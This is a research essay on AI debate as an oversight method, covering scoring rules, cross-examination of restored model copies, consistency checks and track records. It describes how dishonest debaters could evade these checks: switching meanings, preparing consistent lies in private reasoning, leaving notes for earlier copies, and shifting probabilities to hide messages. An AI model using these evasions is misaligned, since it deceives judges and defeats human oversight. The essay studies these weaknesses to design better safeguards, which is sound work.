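The Brier score is a standard example. Its penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Suppose Bob is 70% sure that expedited service takes two weeks. If he says 70%, his penalty is 0.09 when the claim is true and 0.49 when it is false, an average of 0.21. The average would be 0.30 if he claimed certainty and 0.25 if he said 50%. In general, misstating his confidence by *e* adds *e*² to the average penalty, so bluffing raises it as much as needless hedging by the same amount.

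But Bob also wants to win the debate. Suppose every extra percentage point of stated confidence raises his chance of winning by one point, and each unit of Brier penalty is as bad for him as losing *s* wins. He then does best by stating a probability 1/(2*s*) above the one he believes. With *s* at 1, he claims certainty. With *s* at 10, he says 75%, only 5 points above what he believes.

The larger charge brings back the original problem, because Bob now loses 2.1 wins on average by honestly stating 70% and none by staying silent. Designers could refund 2.5 wins for every claim, so that no honest statement loses a debater wins on average. Debaters could then collect points by listing obvious truths, such as that Bali is an island, so someone would have to decide which claims are relevant enough to score.

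Unreliable checks do more damage, because a proper scoring rule rewards a debater for predicting the auditors' verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. If auditors recognise only 60% of false claims and pass the rest as true, a debater that knows its claim is false gets the best expected score by stating 40% confidence that the claim is true.

Irving and colleagues also want debaters to state their confidence, but for a different reason. An argument may combine several weak pieces of evidence, and the opponent should be able to attack a weak piece only if the debater has overstated it. They caution that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. A model may do better by learning when to answer than by learning to report its confidence as a number. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models, which were penalised directly for errors, with one that expressed its confidence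 in words and answered only above a threshold. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but the directly penalised models scored higher when errors did, especially when the penalty was heavy.

### Making vagueness costly

A simpler remedy is to lower *v*. With a penalty of 4, reducing the value of a vague claim from 0.4 to 0 lowers the threshold from 88% to 80%. To lower it to 70%, designers would have to deduct half a point for a vague claim. A debater that is only 50% sure would then lose half a point for honest doubt, because it would still choose the vague claim over a precise one that loses 1.5 points on average.

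Wang and colleagues tested a more selective approach that also rewards a model for the points it includes. For each question, two other models each wrote a checklist of points, and a third merged the lists. The reward gave a weight of 0.5 to having no unsupported sentences, 0.4 to covering the checklist, and 0.1 to beating an answer from the untrained model. Qwen and DeepSeek both improved on their starting points in support and coverage. Qwen reached 27% fully supported answers with a coverage score of 0.50, and DeepSeek reached 38% with a score of 0.46. Both said more than under the strict penalty, but fewer of their answers were fully supported.

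The checklist and the penalty were both necessary. When only the checklist counted, the share of Qwen's answers that were fully supported fell to 10%. Replacing the checklist with a general reward for supported sentences led Qwen to make more claims than before training but cover fewer of the required points. Rewarding debaters for detail in itself would probably produce the same padding. Before the debate starts, a judge could instead list the questions they need answered, such as the passport time, the total price and the weather, and deduct points only when a debater leaves one of them open.

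### Letting the opponent demand precision

Courts rely on the other side's lawyer to deal with evasive answers. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the testimony of Samuel Bronston, a film producer questioned at a bankruptcy hearing about his company's assets. Asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, he said no. Asked whether he had ever had any, he replied that the company had had one in Zurich for about six months. Both answers were true. But for nearly five years Bronston had also kept a personal account in Geneva, where his deposits and cheques totalled more than $180,000.

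A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. The statute punishes witnesses for stating something they do not believe, and Bronston had only implied something he did not believe. One more question would have exposed the evasion, so the Court left the remedy to the "questioner's acuity". It also worried that people might be afraid to testify if they risked prosecution whenever a jury thought an answer misleading, much as a debater under a heavy fine avoids saying anything definite.

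The Court noted that fraud law is stricter about misleading selections of true facts, because the person making the statements usually chooses and arranges them. In testimony, the lawyers and the judge largely control what the witness discloses. A debater giving a prepared argument chooses and arranges the facts, so the Court's leniency toward witnesses makes sense for debate only if the opponent can ask questions and get answers.

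Designers could let one debater, Alice, require her opponent, Bob, to restate a vague claim with a number, a date or a definition. Bob could answer, say he doesn't know and defend that statement, or lose the point. He might have to replace "quick" with "within three weeks", which would leave him little room to reinterpret the claim later. Alice might abuse the rule by demanding precision on trivial matters to expose Bob to fines even when he is honest, but a limit of two or three demands per debate would make her choose carefully. The greater weakness is that Alice has to notice the evasion, which the questioning lawyer in Bronston v. United States failed to do.

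### Fining only confident claims that mattered

Perjury law covers only statements that matter to the case. Designers could similarly limit fines to false claims that a debater made confidently and that affected the verdict. Bob could then say with 60% confidence that the passport will take two weeks, and he wouldn't be fined if he were wrong. Debaters would have less reason to withhold tentative ideas, and auditors could save their most expensive checks for the claims that decided the debate.

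A fixed cut-off gives debaters a reason to stay just below it. If fines start at 90% confidence, a liar will claim 89%. The rule works better if the judge gives claims less weight as the stated confidence falls, because a liar then has to be less persuasive to escape the fine. But a judge is unlikely to treat 89% and 90% very differently. Applying a scoring rule below the cut-off would partly solve this problem.

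With an AI judge, auditors could test whether a claim mattered by deleting it from the transcript and asking for a new verdict. If the judge's verdicts vary, they would need to repeat the test several times. The test fails if Bob tells two lies and either alone would have won him the debate, because deleting one leaves the verdict unchanged. Auditors would have to delete all the known falsehoods together, and even then a lie they had not found could keep the verdict the same.

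### Accurate claims and a correct verdict

None of these remedies prevents a debater from using true statements to influence what the judge believes about something other than the question under debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is unsafe while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The verdict is correct, so the opponent gains nothing by objecting. Bronston's answer, by contrast, misled his questioner about the subject of the question itself.

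Holland and colleagues study a mathematical version based on doubly-efficient debate with stated probabilities, where the opponent can successfully challenge only errors above a set tolerance. The debater stating the probabilities can shift each one slightly up or down to signal the answer to a hidden question. Holland and colleagues prove that small enough shifts barely affect its chance of winning, while the information in the transcript builds up over many steps. (They measure what the transcript reveals, not whether the judge notices it or believes it.)

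The threat assumes the debater has a goal besides winning, which training on verdicts is not meant to give it. If it has one, a penalty for inaccurate probabilities is generally not enough, because the debater may value the other goal more than avoiding the penalty. Holland and colleagues instead let the opponent challenge estimates that persistently lean in one direction. Averaging over 100 steps can reveal a shift one-tenth as large as a single step can. In their proof, a debater with accurate estimates and a correct case still wins at least 60% of the time, while one that shifts its estimates by more than a set amount wins less than 1% of the time. The verifier must do more work, checking many steps instead of one.

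This catches a debater that distorts its probabilities, but not one that misleads only by selecting its evidence. A debater can show the judge photographs of rusted bolts, leave out equally genuine photographs of flood damage, and still state every probability correctly.

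## Cross-examining earlier copies of a debater

Making Bob define "quick" works only if he doesn't yet know why Alice is asking. Otherwise he can choose whichever definition suits him. Unlike a human witness, a language model can be returned to an earlier point in the debate, because developers can delete the later messages from its context and question it again.

In *Writeup*, a 2020 account of work at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues made this a rule of debate. The debaters in their experiments were people. One defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and the other defended a wrong one, before a judge who knew less physics. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate.

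In early free-text debates, even smart judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably tell who was right. Dishonest players could evade questions. When an honest player asked whether a water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density, the dishonest one asked what "varying" meant and then asked a question of its own. The team then made each round focus on a single disputed claim, with the last round deciding the winner. But each argument had to fit into 250 characters, which left room for ambiguity, and dishonest players used whichever meaning suited the claim under attack.

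Cross-examination was the team's answer to ambiguity. It works as follows:

1. A debater picks an earlier claim, objection or answer by its opponent.
2. It writes a question of up to 200 characters.
3. The organisers restore a copy of the opponent as it stood just after making that statement, with no knowledge of anything later.
4. The copy answers in up to 200 characters.
5. The questioner can put the same question to perhaps ten fresh copies, then choose which answer to quote to the judge.

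The judge reads only the quoted exchanges, so the questioning takes up little of the judge's time. The rules also tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so a debater loses if there is compelling evidence that it lied.

### The iceberg with two meanings

An iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a full tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so the tub overflows. This is wrong, because a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water and the escaping air weighs almost nothing. But the argument sounds right because "the iceberg" can mean two things.

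| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the tub overflow? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes | No, because the ice only takes up space that the air used to fill |
| The ice and the air | No | Yes |

If the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases, the liar says it meant the ice alone. If the honest debater instead attacks the claim that the tub overflows, the liar says it meant the ice and the air. Barnes and colleagues found that explaining this switch did not work reliably within the space allowed.

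In cross-examination, the honest debater asks a copy of the liar, restored to the moment after it made the argument, which meaning it intended. The copy doesn't know which step the honest debater will attack, so it cannot choose the safer meaning. If it answers "the ice alone", the honest debater attacks the overflow, and if it answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the increase in displacement. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater quotes the contradiction. An honest argument holds under a single meaning, so an honest debater can give that meaning every time.

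The copy can still learn something from the question itself. A question about ice and air suggests that the opponent has noticed the ambiguity, though it does not show which step the opponent will attack.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

With perfect players, ordinary debate lets a judge with limited time settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination extends this to NEXP, the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check, though the proof may be exponentially long. For a problem that takes 100 bits to state, the proof might have around 2<sup>100</sup> entries, far more than anyone could write down, but the judge needs to see only a few of them.

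For example, suppose a debater lies about the result of a calculation with a trillion steps, and the computer's memory at each step is too large to show the judge. The honest debater asks copies of the liar about the memory halfway through, which reveals whether the error comes before or after that point. Another 39 halvings narrow the error down to one step, which the judge can check. The liar could try to escape by changing its account of the memory at that step, but a copy from the start of the debate would contradict it.

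The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, that the copies cannot communicate, and that each debater knows how the other would answer. No real model could work out a proof with 2<sup>100</sup> entries, so the result describes how much the rules could achieve with ideal players.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a more modest result that is closer to practice, for doubly-efficient debate with judges who answer consistently. Without cross-examination, the judge's work grows with the amount of memory the calculation uses. Cross-examination removes this dependence, so the judge's work depends mainly on the length of a single question to a human.

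### What the team saw with human debaters

The team could not copy its human debaters, so it devised two substitutes. In the first, a player who gets a surprising answer can take the debate back to the statement in question. The other player commits to an answer there, and they replay the debate from that point. This depends on good faith, because a losing player could otherwise keep going back forever.

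Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed to help and looked promising in several examples, but they give no win rates, and they still described the 90% figure as a target. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Barnes said that saved copies had made the debate mechanism feel much more promising. Barnes ran the debates, so this impression is informed, but it isn't based on a reported measurement.

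The second substitute, which the researchers had not tested, uses teams of two. Alice and Bob each have a partner who leaves the room before the debate starts. If Alice suspects that Bob has tailored an answer to later events, Bob's partner reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads both answers and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. If the guess is correct, Alice's team wins the debate.

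Commenters on the write-up quickly found a flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team with less than a 50% chance of winning should always make a challenge, whether or not anyone has lied. One commenter suggested asking Bob and his partner a yes-or-no question instead, and having Bob lose if their answers differ. But the same commenter pointed out that Alice could then ask something so obscure that two honest people might well disagree.

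### How a dishonest debater could survive questioning

Obscure questions cause the same trouble for AI copies. Honest copies might split evenly on whether an air bubble is really "part of" an iceberg, so an opponent who questioned ten of them would almost certainly get contradictory answers. The rule that lets the questioner choose which answer to quote makes this worse, because a judge who saw all ten answers could at least tell an even split from a lie.

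A dishonest debater can also refuse to be specific. Its copy might reply that the question is badly framed and has no true or false answer. Barnes and colleagues argue that the debater should then be unable to rely on the disputed claim later, because the opponent can quote the refusal, but they think some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

Training may also be unstable. A debater does better when its copies agree with each other and its opponent can't predict their answers, but the opponent is a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose unless they make the same move. A predictable team gets beaten, but teammates who choose at random often fail to match. They think this kind of game has no equilibrium for training to reach.

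The most serious weakness is the obfuscated argument, which is too large for either debater to check. Barnes ran into a small example while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. Without friction, they had to squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, and Barnes could not find the flaw in the argument.

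Cross-examination doesn't help here, because a debater can answer every question consistently without knowing where the errors in its own argument are. An honest debater is also unlikely to find an error by guessing. If an argument has about a million steps and 16 errors, a debater who halves it 20 times, choosing a half at random each time, will reach an error about once in 65,000 attempts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the problem open for arguments too long for people to check in full.

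### Questioning language models

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of cross-examination between language models, though it involved no debate. One model questioned another about its factual claims and then decided whether they were true. In one example, a model had claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera, but when asked directly who the god of marriage was, it said Hymenaeus. The examiner caught more than 70% of false claims, and more than 80% of the claims it rejected were false. Just asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught 18% to 36% of the false claims.

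These results show that questions can expose errors a model isn't trying to hide. A debater that loses whenever it contradicts itself would learn to stay consistent, which would be easy in this set-up because the model under questioning could see its earlier answers. A precision of 80% would also be a poor basis for fines, since up to one fine in five would fall on a true claim.

Later debate experiments have either let judges question live debaters or allowed no questions during the debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two GPT-4o debaters argued over factual claims for three rounds, and human judges could question either of them after each round. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debaters wrote each round's arguments simultaneously, and the judge asked questions only in a comparison condition with a single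 AI adviser. A live debater has read all the earlier rounds when it answers a judge, so it can still choose a convenient meaning for its earlier words.

There seems to be no published test of restored copies in debates between trained language models. Prover-estimator debate, the newer form meant to handle obfuscated arguments, has no cross-examination. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists combining the two as an open problem.

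Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), however, use the same save-and-restore method without a debate in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. An AI system claims the result of a long calculation that consults human judgement many times. It fixes an encoded record of the calculation but does not send it. The verifier then asks for a few entries. Before each question, the verifier restores the system to the moment it fixed the record. No answer can depend on the other questions, so the system answers as if it were reading from a finished document.

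This removes the need for an honest opponent, but the calculation must be robust, meaning that changing a small share of the human answers would not change the result. A false result then requires many false entries, so a small random sample will probably include one. In a trial on majority votes by a small image classifier, the verifier queried the classifier about 76 times, even for calculations that queried it 67 million times. The verifier's chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion.

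Guan and colleagues ran the trial with an honest program rather than a language model with a reason to lie, so it measured the method's overhead but did not test its security, which rests on their proof. They also admit that a verifier could have estimated these votes by sampling the classifier directly. They warn that the guarantee fails if the system has storage that the verifier does not restore, and this applies equally to debate. A debater with access to a notes file could leave messages for its earlier copies.

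### Turning a contradiction into a fine

Under the 2020 rules, a debater loses the debate for a proven contradiction but faces no further penalty, so a debater who is already losing might as well risk one. Barnes and colleagues also worried that verdicts might do little to teach a model to lie less. The judge's instructions ensure that complete honesty beats dishonesty, but not that a debater who lies twice beats one who lies ten times. (A commenter thought the debater who lied less would tend to win, because the more frequent liar would usually be caught first.) A penalty for each proven contradiction would reward a debater for lying less whenever that led to fewer proven contradictions.

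The opponent probably should not collect the evidence, since it would choose obscure questions and quote the worst answers. Instead, auditors could restore ten copies of the debater from just after it made a claim, ask them all the same question, and compare their answers with the debater's later answer. They could impose a fine only when at least eight copies contradict the later answer. The table compares this rule with one under which an opponent needs only one contradictory copy, assuming the copies' answers are independent.

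| Chance that each copy contradicts the later answer | Opponent finds at least one contradiction | Auditors impose a fine |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, an occasional slip | 18% | almost never |
| 50%, an unsettled question | 99.9% | 5.5% |
| 90%, a clear change of story | almost always | 93% |

The middle row could describe an honest debater facing an obscure question or a liar that has not yet settled on a meaning. Lowering the threshold to five copies would fine each 62% of the time.

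One large advantage of this kind of fine over spot-checks is that auditors don't need to know the truth. If a debater claims that a manager promised a refund in an unrecorded phone call, auditors could ask copies of the debater what day the call took place and how much the manager promised. If the debater made up the call without deciding these details, its copies may invent different ones. Courts keep witnesses out of the room during each other's testimony for a similar reason. Copies of one model are less useful than separate witnesses, though, because they may all invent the same details.

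A careful liar can also work out its whole story in private reasoning before it makes the claim. If the restored copies include that reasoning, they will all tell the same story. The penalty therefore falls on improvised lies and trains debaters to prepare their lies in advance. This is still useful in the iceberg case, because a liar that has committed to one meaning gives the opponent a specific claim to attack and test with spot-checks. It helps much less in the phone call case, where a consistent lie remains safe, at least within a single debate.

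### Why a contradiction proves less than a falsehood

A contradiction between two statements shows at most that one of them is false, whereas a check against the facts can show which one. Sometimes neither statement is false. For example, "the ice alone" and "the ice and the air" are both reasonable definitions, and the debater deceives by switching between them.

An honest debater's answer may also differ from an earlier copy's because it has changed its mind. If Alice makes a good argument halfway through the debate, Bob's later answer should differ from that of a copy of him that never heard it. Penalizing him for this would teach debaters never to concede. Auditors could therefore excuse a debater that openly withdraws its earlier claim, and penalize only one that changes its story while denying that it has. They could also restore a copy from just after Alice's argument and question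 it outside the debate, where it has nothing to gain. If that copy also gives the new answer, the change was probably sincere.

In court, a lawyer who catches a witness in a contradiction usually uses it to impeach the witness, or attack their credibility. The witness normally gets a chance to explain, and the jury decides how much the contradiction matters. DeBenedetto and Peruzzi (2026) argue that legal cross-examination mainly aims at "higher-order defeat" of testimony. Roughly, this means giving the jury reason to doubt that the testimony is good evidence, without necessarily proving any of it false. Quoting a copy to a debate judge serves the same purpose, but the consequences are harsher. A jury can still believe a witness who got a date wrong, but the 2020 rules tell the judge that one debater never lies or misleads, so a single convincing contradiction should decide the debate.

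A separate fine is closer to a perjury charge. Cohen and colleagues quote a courtroom line from a 1957 film, "Were you lying then or are you lying now?" Under the newer of the two main US federal perjury statutes, prosecutors can convict a witness of making two irreconcilable statements under oath without proving which was false. Both statements must matter to the case, and the witness has a defence if they believed each one when they made it. The statute also protects some witnesses who admit a falsehood early enough in the same proceeding, much like the exemption for debaters who withdraw a claim.

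A prosecutor can use only the statements a witness happened to make, and few witnesses flatly contradict themselves under oath. Auditors can create earlier statements whenever they want, by taking a hundred copies of the debater from before it knew why the answer mattered and asking them what it meant. This makes contradictions much easier to find than in court, so more depends on the rules for excusing honest ones.

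## Comparing a debater's statements across debates

A debater can prepare a lie well enough to answer every question about it in one debate, but it may benefit from a different story in the next. Bob gains by saying that expedited passport service takes two weeks when he recommends Bali, but he would gain by saying two months if he were arguing against somebody else's trip there. Either statement might get past the judge who hears it, but anyone who read both would know that at least one was false.

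### How the comparison works

To compare statements across debates, auditors would take four steps:

1. Record each factual claim along with the debater's stated confidence, the date, the side it was arguing for and the evidence it had seen.
2. Search the record for other claims about the same fact or a logically linked one. "Passports take two months" is linked to "you could leave in three weeks", for example.
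3. Test whether the claims could all be true. Two passport times may both be right if one is for March and the other for August.
4. If the claims conflict, fine the debater or check the facts.

They should compare only claims by the same version of the model, because training is supposed to change what a debater says.

The method also works on probabilities. Suppose Bob says in one debate that a hotel in Bali has a 70% chance of having rooms in August, and in another, with the same evidence, that it has a 60% chance of being full. The second statement implies only a 40% chance of rooms, so whatever Bob believes, at least one of his statements is off from his belief by 15 points or more.

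A bettor could profit from this without knowing anything about the hotel. At Bob's prices, a ticket that pays $1 if there are rooms costs 70 cents, and one that pays $1 if the hotel is full costs 60 cents. If the bettor sells Bob both, Bob pays $1.30 and gets back exactly $1. Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

The Brier score gives a similar result. Bob's two figures give a total penalty of 0.45 if there are rooms and 0.65 if there are none. If he had said 55% and 45%, the penalty would have been 0.045 lower either way. Designers could fine him in proportion to that difference without learning whether the hotel was full. The fine would grow with the square of the amount by which the sum of his figures exceeds 100%, so the fine for an excess of 5 points would be 1/36 of the fine for 30.

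None of this shows which figure was wrong, or whether Bob was lying. But a contradiction tells auditors where to look. If two flat statements conflict and auditors check both, they are certain to be checking a false one. If comparisons flag one lie in five, the effect is the same as raising the audit rate from 5% to 20%, which lowers the fine needed to deter lying from about 32 wins to just over 7. (This assumes that the debater can't tell which lies will meet a contradiction.)

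### How often language models contradict themselves

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed tests of this kind for systems whose answers people cannot grade. One test used Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns should not change who is winning, but it moved the program's evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.6% of 200,000 positions. Searching for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. Auditors might similarly find more contradictions by choosing linked questions than by waiting for them to come up.

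Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast future events. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo on simple checks, such as giving the same answer to a reworded question. But 58.8% of its answers strongly violated Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A. In a test on reworded questions, randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations.

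Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten rules and scored each inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it. Bob's 70% and 60% would score about 0.095, more than nine times their threshold for a failure. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. The table shows how often models failed the simplest check, which compares the probabilities a model gives to a claim and its negation. The studies used different thresholds, so their rates are not directly comparable.

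| Model | Tested by | What counts as a failure | Pairs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Fluri and colleagues | Sum more than 20 points from 100% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4 | Fluri and colleagues | Sum more than 20 points from 100% | 10.9% |
| o1-mini | Paleka and colleagues | At least as inconsistent as 50% and 60% | 58% and 52%, on two sets of questions |
| Jev | Li and colleagues | Sum more than 10 points from 100% | 19.0% |
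| Qwen3.8-27B, writing out a probability | Li and colleagues | Sum more than 10 points from 100% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, from its probability of answering "yes" | Li and colleagues | Sum more than 10 points from 100% | 66.5% |

Some newer models pass this check easily. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) found that GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its complement summed to almost exactly 100%. Harder checks still reveal inconsistencies. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, about the next day's share prices, with each question in a separate session. The profit a bettor could guarantee ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked against the most consistent model to 20 cents against the least. By the same measure, a bettor could guarantee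 15 cents per dollar against Bob's two figures.

The most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the same answer in all five repeats 95% of the time, so randomness was not the main cause of its errors. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt made the model up to about ten times less consistent. One of the most damaging was a note that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Debates are full of remarks meant to persuade, so an honest debater could easily give different figures after hearing different opponents.

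### Contradictions that are not lies

A debater assigned to defend Bali in one debate and Alaska in the next will contradict itself by design, so auditors have to compare only its specific factual claims, not the answers it was assigned. They also have to ignore disagreements between the two sides of one debate. Under self-play, both sides are copies of one model, so penalizing disagreement would train them to agree, and the judge would lose the benefit of an opponent.

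Letting debaters choose their sides does not fully solve the problem. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, measured four models' views on moral and other contested questions, then asked which side each would defend. The models often switched to the judge's side when told that the judge was likely to disagree with them, but rarely switched when told nothing about the judge. Auditors would want to know about a debater that tells each judge what that judge wants to hear, but on questions of opinion, neither answer is necessarily false.

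Even measuring the models' views was difficult. Carro and colleagues asked each question five times, and the answers were nearly always stable. But they had to discard 155 of their 300 questions because rewording changed at least one model's answer. Li and colleagues found that when Jev's probabilities for a claim and its negation were added together, the total was off from 100% by 6.4 points on average, about five times what random variation would produce. But Jev's probabilities for two wordings of the same negation also differed by 6 points, so much of the apparent contradiction may come from wording.

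A large record makes such false alarms common. A debater's 1,000 stored claims on related subjects form almost 500,000 pairs. If just one honest pair in 10,000 looked contradictory, auditors would find about 50 apparent contradictions. A fixed fine for each would punish the debater mainly for having said a lot.

Overconfidence can also lead models to contradict each other or themselves. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had debating models privately state their chance of winning after every speech. The two sides' chances should add up to roughly 100%, but in 61.7% of the 60 debates between different models, both sides ended at least 75% confident of winning. Average confidence rose from 73% before the models saw any opposing argument to 83% at the end.

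Average confidence also rose, from 64% to 75%, when models debated copies of themselves. When the researchers told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, confidence still rose to 57%, though no debate then ended with both sides above 75%. Across all 240 debates, both sides were above 75% in 32.5%. The models had no obvious reason to bluff in a private estimate, so a fine for these contradictions would mostly have punished poor self-assessment.

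Auditors who find two conflicting arguments from the same debater can't assume that the better one is sincere. Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they argued for their measured beliefs, but when another model compared individual arguments without knowing the debaters' views, it rated the arguments against those views as clearer and more relevant.

The persuasiveness result is also weaker than it looks, because the judge's own opinions evidently mattered a great deal. In debates where both sides wrote simultaneously, the judge's verdicts on a question agreed with each other 84.5% of the time on average, whoever was arguing. If the debaters shared the judge's opinions, they would have seemed more persuasive when arguing for their beliefs because the judge already agreed.

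### How a consistency fine can protect a lie

A debater that always says a passport takes two weeks never contradicts itself, even if the figure is false. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance would pass three of their ten consistency checks, including the one on negations. Such a forecaster still breaks some rules of probability, since its chances for three mutually exclusive outcomes would add up to 150%. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests might detect lies because it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth, but a debater lying about passport times needs to remember only one false figure.

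Sticking to a lie can still hurt a debater. If the passport time matters in ten debates and the lie "two weeks" helps Bob in five of them, he has to repeat it in the other five, where the truth would have helped him. If the stakes are equal, he gains nothing overall. Consistency checks therefore deter lies that help in some debates and hurt in others, but they do little against a lie that always helps, such as a debater's false claim about its own reliability.

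Fining both statements when a debater contradicts itself can train it to lie more. Suppose a model in training says that passports take two weeks in 80% of the debates where they come up, and tells the truth, two months, in the other 20%. Auditors compare its statements in random pairs and fine both whenever they conflict. A false statement then has a 20% chance of being fined, and a true one has an 80% chance. Training therefore pushes the model towards whatever it already says most often, which here is the lie.

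*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports some experimental evidence of a similar effect. Researchers deliberately gave models bad habits, then trained them to be consistent. The training reduced some erratic failures, such as cheating on the measure used to grade the models, but it strengthened habits that were already coherent, especially sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Ordinary models might respond differently, but debaters could easily learn sycophancy from trying to please a judge.

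Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, are more optimistic about this kind of training. They argue that many failures are visible only when someone compares a model's answers to related questions. But they would combine consistency training with ordinary rewards for useful answers, because a model could otherwise avoid contradictions by saying very little.

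Improving one kind of consistency may not improve others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering, strong violations on negations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy particular checks. It became more consistent on those checks, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved.

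Auditors can avoid rewarding the more common falsehood by checking the facts before imposing a fine. When they can't check, as with an unrecorded phone call, a contradiction is a reason to give both statements less weight, but it is a poor basis for a fine.

### Quotas over many reports

Auditors can sometimes detect lying in aggregate without finding a single contradiction. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) considered people who make many similar reports and have a reason to exaggerate. They proposed limiting how often each person can give each answer, based on how often honest people would give it. Someone who wants to call every preference strong then has to save that answer for the cases that matter most. In their model, where the cases are independent and the frequencies are known, the share of false reports shrinks towards zero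 as the number of cases grows.

Suppose a critic reviews 100 solutions, 30 of which are wrong. It earns an average of 1 point for objecting to a wrong solution and 0.4 for objecting to a correct one, because some of its false objections convince the judge. Without a limit, it objects to every solution and earns 58 points on average. With a quota of 30 objections, its best strategy is to object to the 30 wrong solutions, because replacing any of them with a correct one would lose it 0.6 points on average.

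Designers could also count the critic's objections without limiting them. If they know that exactly 30 of the 100 solutions are wrong and the critic objects to 45, at least 15 objections are unfounded, though they can't tell which ones from the count. If they know only that 30% of solutions are wrong in the long run, 45 objections don't prove that any are unfounded, because an accurate critic would object to 45 or more about one time in 1,000. With only ten solutions, the count is weak evidence, because an accurate critic would object to five or more 15% of the time.

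A count like this would have flagged the Google DeepMind critic that rarely conceded by the end of training, even though only about a quarter of the solutions it was then reviewing were wrong. The count would not have shown whether the critic was lying or had become bad at recognising correct solutions.

The method needs a reliable base rate, and training can change that rate. If the solver improves until only 20% of solutions are wrong, a quota of 30 objections per 100 solutions allows ten false objections. Designers would have to keep estimating the rate from spot-checks. A quota also limits only the total number of objections. A critic that gained equally from every objection could approve ten wrong solutions, object to ten correct ones, and stay within the quota.

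### A witness's earlier statements

When a witness's testimony conflicts with something they said before the trial, the traditional federal rule makes the jury's use of the earlier statement depend on how the witness made it. If the witness was under oath at a trial, hearing or deposition, the jury may accept the earlier version as true and reject the testimony. Otherwise it may use the earlier statement only to decide how far to believe the witness. (A federal advisory committee proposed dropping this distinction in 2024.)

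A debate judge could use Bob's earlier claim in the second way. The judge would see what he said about passports in the other debate, along with the date and the side he was on, and ask him to explain. He might have a good answer, for example that the passport office has since cleared its backlog. If not, the judge could disregard what he says about passports and still consider the rest of his case. This penalty is much smaller than a fine, but it does less harm when the contradiction is honest.

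Courts are stricter with the parties to a lawsuit. Under a doctrine called judicial estoppel, a party that wins a case on one version of the facts generally cannot rely on the opposite version in a later case. A similar rule for debate would stop Bob from winning once with "two weeks" and again with "two months". But if "two weeks" was the lie, the rule would also stop him from correcting it. Courts can make an exception when the earlier position was an honest mistake, and a debate rule would need one for any debater that openly withdraws a false claim.

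## Lasting identities and track records

Bob's old claim about passports can count against him in a new debate only if the judge knows he made it. A persistent identity, a label that links a debater's conduct in many debates to one record, would routinely give judges that information. A lie could then reduce the debater's credibility in every later debate.

### What has to persist

A debater's reputation can carry over from one debate to the next only if four conditions hold. The debater's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, must stay similar enough for past conduct to predict future conduct. A label must connect those weights to earlier debates. Somebody must record the results of spot-checks and comparisons under that label. And a judge or operator must treat the debater differently because of that record.

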